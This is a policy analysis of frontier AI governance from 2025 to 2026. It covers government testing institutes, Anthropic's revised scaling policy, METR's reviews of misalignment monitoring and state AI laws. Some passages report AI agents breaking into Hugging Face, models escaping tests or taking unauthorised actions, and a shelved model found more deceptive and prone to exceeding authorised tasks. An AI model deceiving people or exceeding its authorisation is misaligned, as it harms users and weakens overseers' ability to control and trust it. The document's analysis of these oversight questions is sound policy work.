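Under the capacity argument, the skills government gains from testing are supposed to make later law possible as well as produce good tests, and Britain has had longer than anyone to show this. In March 2025 the government still said it intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). That October, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about giving the institute binding regulatory functions by describing its research, and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In May 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to make AI development responsible, and the first item in Narayan's answer, as recorded by Westminster Brief, was "building deep capability in Government" through the institute.

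After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). By October Narayan was preparing to say that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But the bill he planned to amend deals with the cyber defences of essential services, and nothing announced about it would give UK AISI a right to test frontier models. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, which was still voluntary three years after the institute's launch.

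This counts against the claim that voluntary testing leads to law, but not decisively. Ministers may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of losing investment or quarrelling with Washington. It's hard to know whether Britain would have legislated sooner without an institute to point to. The institute has clearly influenced what the government believes. Burnham based his warning on a letter from its staff, who wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Three years earlier, a prime minister would have had to rely on the companies or outside academics for such a judgement. Burnham also wants an international agreement on AI in 2027, and the institute is to publish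 proposed standards for it. If governments adopt them, the capacity argument will look much stronger.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to older industries in which companies helped improve their own safety. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can be important to AI safety because such initiatives use companies' expertise and resources. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

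American aviation relies heavily on confidential incident reporting. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year and soon handed it to the space agency, NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

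After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visit each plant about every two years. They watch the operators at work, then give the company a confidential assessment and a rating. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

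A regulator backed both systems. Pilots had a reason to accept NASA's bargain because the FAA could otherwise punish them. INPO's industry inspectors noticed and understood the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania early, but INPO's repeated criticism before 1987 had little effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

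CAISI and UK AISI resemble NASA in this comparison. They are technically capable, keep confidences, and can't punish anyone, which may be why companies give them models with the safeguards removed. Companies would probably show less to a tester that could block a release, and this is the best reply to the complaint that the institutes lack that power. But it is a reason to separate the tester from the enforcer, as American aviation did, rather than to have no enforcer. When the institutes began this work, neither country had given another body the power to enforce their findings.

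AI companies would find peer inspection harder to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost nothing by teaching one another, and all of them knew that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. AI companies also share the risk of a public backlash, but they compete for the same customers and researchers. An engineer from OpenAI inspecting Anthropic would see what OpenAI most wants to know, a problem that government testers avoid.

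### Testing as a way out of state law

In January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed exempting companies that take part in voluntary federal testing from state AI law. Lehane (2025) had suggested an earlier version in OpenAI's advice to the White House on its AI Action Plan. It described a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. Companies would share knowledge and access in return for secret intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the state's governor had vetoed in September 2024. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would need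 an act of Congress.

The link between testing and state law had some precedent. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the agreements of August 2024 came as California's legislators were about to vote on SB 1047. The timing does not prove motive, since the US institute had been set up to test models and needed agreements with some companies anyway. Lehane's proposal is better evidence because it makes the trade explicit.

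There is a reasonable case for it. He counted 781 AI bills in the states in the first months of 2025. A national agency with access to classified information is also better placed than a state legislature to judge whether a model helps with biological weapons. A reward would bring in companies that might otherwise stay away, which would partly answer the objection about discretion.

The weakness is that the 2025 text protects "participating companies" without requiring a model to pass its tests or a company to repair what the testers find. A developer with terrible results would be as well protected as one with excellent results. A company could also presumably leave a purely voluntary scheme whenever it liked, and Lehane doesn't explain what would then happen to its exemption. Aviation's bargain was much narrower. A pilot who reports a mistake may escape the penalty for it, but the rule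 still applies to the next flight. Lehane would remove the state's rule without a federal one to replace it.

A different version might avoid this criticism. Congress could exempt companies from particular state duties only while they met federal duties at least as strict. CAISI would do the testing, and another agency could enforce the results. Companies would still get a single national standard, and the institute's experience would serve the purpose that defenders of voluntary testing have claimed for it. But federal oversight would then be mandatory, which is more than Lehane offered in 2025.

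## Company safety policies and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Government testers can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company decides what to do next. In a safety framework, a company tries to make that decision before a launch date is close. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and in Seoul other companies promised to publish their own.

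### How an if-then policy works

The company first names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It tests new models for that ability and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses training or release until they are. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept such a rule, because it places little burden on the company until a model nears the threshold.

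Biological weapons are the best-developed example. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, include the classifiers that British and American testers attacked and stronger protection against theft of the model weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and says the policy pushed its staff to build better classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). That is the company's own account, but other companies have since built similar classifiers.

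Testing has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is different from producing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards as a precaution when the risk was unclear.

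Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this unclear, the company that the rule would restrict has to judge whether it applies.

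Anthropic has also checked its own compliance, and in October 2024 it reported several small departures from the policy's first version, including a round of tests finished three days late. It judged that the departures had posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is reasonable, but a regulated company could not have extended its own deadline after missing it.

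### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable before the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that this promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firmer than it was.

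Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier policy.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause training and release, subject to the exception | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from theft by hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Doubling the pace of AI progress |
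| Duty at that threshold | Written case that risks are acceptable | Pursue published safety goals; a written case is only an industry recommendation |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a limited commitment to delay in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither case covers the most likely danger, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

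Anthropic removed the nearer research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that its latest model had crossed it. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although by its own assessment the old policy did not yet require one. Still, a rule of this kind is supposed to matter when it becomes difficult to follow, and Anthropic relaxed this one just as that was about to happen.

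### The roadmap, risk reports and outside review

In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap therefore seems to get work done, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

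Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, must approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This gives the trust a veto it otherwise lacks, but the veto exists only in a company policy that the board can change after consulting the trust.

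Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether that is the case. In April 2026 the company also gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report.

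### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic presented the rewrite as a response to competition. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put some later safeguards in place, and the research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

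Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Without the promise, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous and release it anyway. This may make its reports more honest, but readers will then learn about risks that the company has already decided to take.

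They were critical at first but became more favourable on closer study. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They consider the last the best. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, but they accept that the promise had some force, because breaking it would have brought public anger and perhaps regulation. They also accept that an actual pause would have warned governments far more effectively than a report. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release its most capable models.

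Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, cited the rewrite in October among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters and its support for California's SB 53. The list is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic never makes sacrifices, but a weaker answer to Calvin's point about the policy. Anthropic chose each of those sacrifices at the time, whereas the promise was meant to bind the company when it might choose differently.

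Anthropic's reasoning supports the critics' claim about incentives, whether or not it is right about the AI race, because the company most identified with safety concluded that it could not promise to pause on its own. Williams and Freund think this logic obliges Anthropic to push for regulation, and in March 2026 they found its efforts too weak. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation.

They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also retreated from their pledges to pause, but Anthropic's rewrite can't fully explain this, because OpenAI had added an exception ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment,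 and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions would prevent a sudden collapse in standards but might not prevent a slow decline, because a company can lower its standards a long way and still be slightly more careful than its most careless competitor. If several companies have such exceptions, the least careful developer determines how much protection the others must still provide.

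### The incentive to proceed, in numbers

A simple example with two companies shows why promises come under this pressure. Each has a model whose safeguards are not ready and can either hold it back or proceed. The numbers are illustrative and measure how well each company does overall, with company A's result first.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
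| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by proceeding. A is better off proceeding whatever B does, and so is B whatever A does. Both proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. A promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome unless breaking it carries a penalty.

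Suppose a government imposes a fine of F on any company it catches proceeding, and inspectors detect a violation with probability p. Proceeding then costs an average of pF in fines. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − pF by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 − pF by proceeding. Either way, A does better by holding back only if pF is greater than 1. A fine of 5 with a 10% chance of detection costs 0.5 on average, so the companies still proceed. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the average cost is 1.5, and they hold back.

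Deterrence requires both inspection and a penalty, and no fine is large enough if nobody inspects. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the lack of a penalty as an objection to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators at Anthropic and bank regulators, who have an effect because the government can punish banks. Outside evaluators can still have some effect because public embarrassment can act as a small penalty, but it may be too small when a launch is worth billions.

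The fine must also apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, B proceeds and gets 4, while A holds back and gets nothing. An American company might say the same of a law that did not bind its Chinese competitors.

Even without a fine, the result changes if proceeding alone is worth less, say 2 instead of 4. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B proceeds, A should still proceed. Mutual restraint can therefore last once it exists, but so can a race, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and proceeding is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is more than one half.

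If researchers and customers prefer careful companies, a careless one gains less by going ahead alone. This is the logic of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. Anthropic's conditional promise to match careful competitors makes sense if researchers and customers have this preference, though the company concedes that it will often lack information about what competitors are doing. Inspectors could supply that information even without the power to punish.

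Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to lead such a race, and so encourages others to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. He doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The history of safety frameworks partly supports Amodei. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, and the practice spread from one company to twelve. But most of the leading companies that promised to pause have retreated from that promise, which could have required a very large sacrifice.

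### When companies held back in 2026

Companies have nevertheless delayed valuable models without an order from any government. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

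A safety test therefore stopped a planned product at one of the companies that critics most distrust. However, OpenAI chose the standard and ran the tests itself, and outsiders could not check how far short the model fell or whether its predecessors would have passed. Withholding the model also made some commercial sense, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November. A model that was excellent for customers but dangerous to everyone else would test OpenAI's standards harder.

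Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some training that summer, after their models broke out of tests or took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's interruption lasted several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei also said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails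 in new essay*.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That is a substantial sacrifice for a company in a close race. Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

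Anthropic delayed training nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Amodei presented the delay as a decision to adopt a higher standard, not as something the policy required. In April the company had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. The activation of ASL-3 in 2025 is better evidence that a written policy can force it to do so.

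The six-week delay may have done little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. The estimate also depends on a model of AI progress that nobody has been able to check against events.

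Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is describing Anthropic's position against its competitors and Lifland is describing when dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. If giving that up delays dangerous AI by only a few days, a company acting alone loses much of its lead for little general benefit, which is roughly what Anthropic argued in February.

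Amodei announced another measure that might achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this practice throughout a period in which AI increasingly does AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has more effect because it slows each step in which one model helps build the next.

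### METR's reviews as a test of outside checking

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gave METR a chance to check the company's reasoning. Much of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably prevent milder forms from causing a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from its models as of July was low.

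In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but largely for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low therefore weakens as models become more capable.

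METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review was clearly useful here, because anyone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish such an unflattering assessment.

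The terms of the review were weak, though. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's argument but not check the facts in it. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions at the company's request. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously. The veto also gave Anthropic more control than it had promised in version 3.0 for its formal outside reviews, where it would restrict only confidential information.

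METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording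 mattered because a factor of two was the threshold Anthropic had set in February, before revising it.

None of this obliged Anthropic to act. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to continue, whatever a reviewer concludes. A few weeks after the two reviews, Anthropic announced its training delay, which was partly meant to improve alignment. METR may have had some influence, but the timing doesn't prove it.

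Some failures are much easier to check for than misalignment. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded its February verdict. Anthropic names these classifiers as its policy's main success. The promise to publish regular reports led to the disclosure, but only long after the lapse began. METR's review of the February report could not be expected to catch the lapse, because it covered only the section on automated research (METR, 2026).

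An inspector with access to Anthropic's systems could have established whether the filters were running. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might secretly work against its developers, and that companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on them. Until the science improves, a law could make companies open their records to inspectors and punish false statements about their safeguards, but inspectors would still have to rely largely on judgement to decide whether a model is safe.

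## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

When a company rewrites or breaks its safety framework, outside reviewers can do little but object, whereas a law can add a penalty. Congress had passed no such law, so American companies first faced binding rules on frontier models from the states. California's legislature made the first attempt in 2024 with a bill stricter than the state laws that followed.

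### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered adapted versions of these models if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Probably no model then on sale was large enough to be covered, but the next generation was likely to be.

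Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. It also had to protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or significantly help someone cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

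The bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. As CSIS notes, the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

Companies would still have written their own protocols, much as they write safety frameworks. But they would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, and courts would have decided whether they had done so. A developer that fully followed a weak protocol could therefore still have broken the law.

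The attorney general would have enforced the bill through lawsuits. Most penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction. No official would have had to approve a model in advance, as under a licensing system, but the attorney general would have had a clear legal way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

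### The fight over the bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was particularly worried about open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot control what other people do with them.

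Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill in July, and legislators made many of them. They narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred and dropped a proposed new state agency. On the day of OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders. They feared that rules for the largest models would also hurt the small companies that build on them. Among academics, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li of Stanford thought it would harm university research and open models. Li also had a commercial interest, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

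In September more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had signed the open letter that June, wrote separately that OpenAI's opposition disappointed but did not surprise them. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but his company was now opposing the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to models based on their size and cost, even if they were not used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

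### Self-interest or a flawed bill?

If the claim about financial incentives is right, companies should oppose a bill that could delay a launch, and three of the largest did oppose SB 1047. OpenAI's opposition is the strongest evidence, because a year earlier the company had advocated licensing, which would have restricted it more than the bill. Kwon's argument about federal responsibility was reasonable, but no federal bill was close to passing, so defeating SB 1047 left companies with no binding rule for the time being.

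The bill had real problems. Courts would have had to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, but as Helen Toner told the Senate that same month, there was no agreed method for assessing a model's risks. A company could not have known in advance what a jury would accept. The liability rules were also awkward for open-weight models, which matter to many researchers with no financial stake in Meta.

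Anthropic cautiously supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it, although they faced much the same commercial pressure. Incentives alone therefore don't determine a company's position. But Anthropic already had a safety framework of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a company without one. Anthropic had also obtained weaker enforcement before giving its support.

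Newsom's stated reason also looks less important in hindsight. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and so misses small, dangerous models too, but places far lighter duties on the companies above the threshold. That suggests he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about where the threshold was set.

The companies' response to SB 53 is better evidence of their motives than the fight over SB 1047, because Wiener left out most of what they had objected to, including the shutdown requirement and new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before it passed. In August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written to Newsom asking that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*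 (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both Californian bills (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

Calvin is not a neutral source, since he campaigned for these bills and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. But Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. On balance, I think the record fits a company that wanted some regulation and worked to keep it light.

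### What the three states enacted

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on frontier AI. They reported in June 2025, stressing transparency and third-party testing. The next month Wiener expanded SB 53 into what his office called a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" for the largest companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

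New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

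Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), major frontier developers must have an independent audit every year.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
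| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
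| Independent audit | Every year | Optional | Optional | Every year |

Audits have been the most contested item. According to CSIS, California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the same requirement, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition. Both states now only require a company to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Governor Newsom's own experts had recommended third-party evaluation, so it is hard to explain California's decision to remove it by the state's evidence alone.

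Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to be audited, whereas they can decline voluntary reviews such as METR's. How much an audit reveals will depend on who picks the auditor and what records the auditor may see.

### A promise the state can enforce

SB 53 changes the legal status of a safety framework more than its content. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its danger thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it decides whether to deploy a model. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are adequate. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its published framework. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

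Under SB 53, a company would break the law if, for example, its framework promised outside testers two weeks with each new model and it gave them three days because a rival was about to launch. An employee responsible for assessing the model's risks could report this to the attorney general with legal protection. In 2024, the company would have risked only embarrassment. Giving testers three days, or no access at all, would still be legal if the framework had never mentioned them.

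The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague. It also lets them change those promises without anyone's approval, though a developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

These laws are still an improvement on voluntary commitments. Withdrawing a promise publicly takes some preparation and invites criticism, so it is harder to do in the last week before a launch, when a developer is most tempted to do it. A large developer that missed its own deadline for a framework, as xAI did in 2025, could now face a penalty.

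### How large the penalties are

The maximum penalties have fallen sharply since 2024. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of training, so the table assumes a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train.

| Law | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | $100 million | $300 million |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | $10 million | $30 million |
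| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |

The comparison makes SB 1047's penalties look slightly stronger than they were, because most of them required actual harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's do not. As Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes, SB 53's $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a company with many violations could owe more.

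For a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

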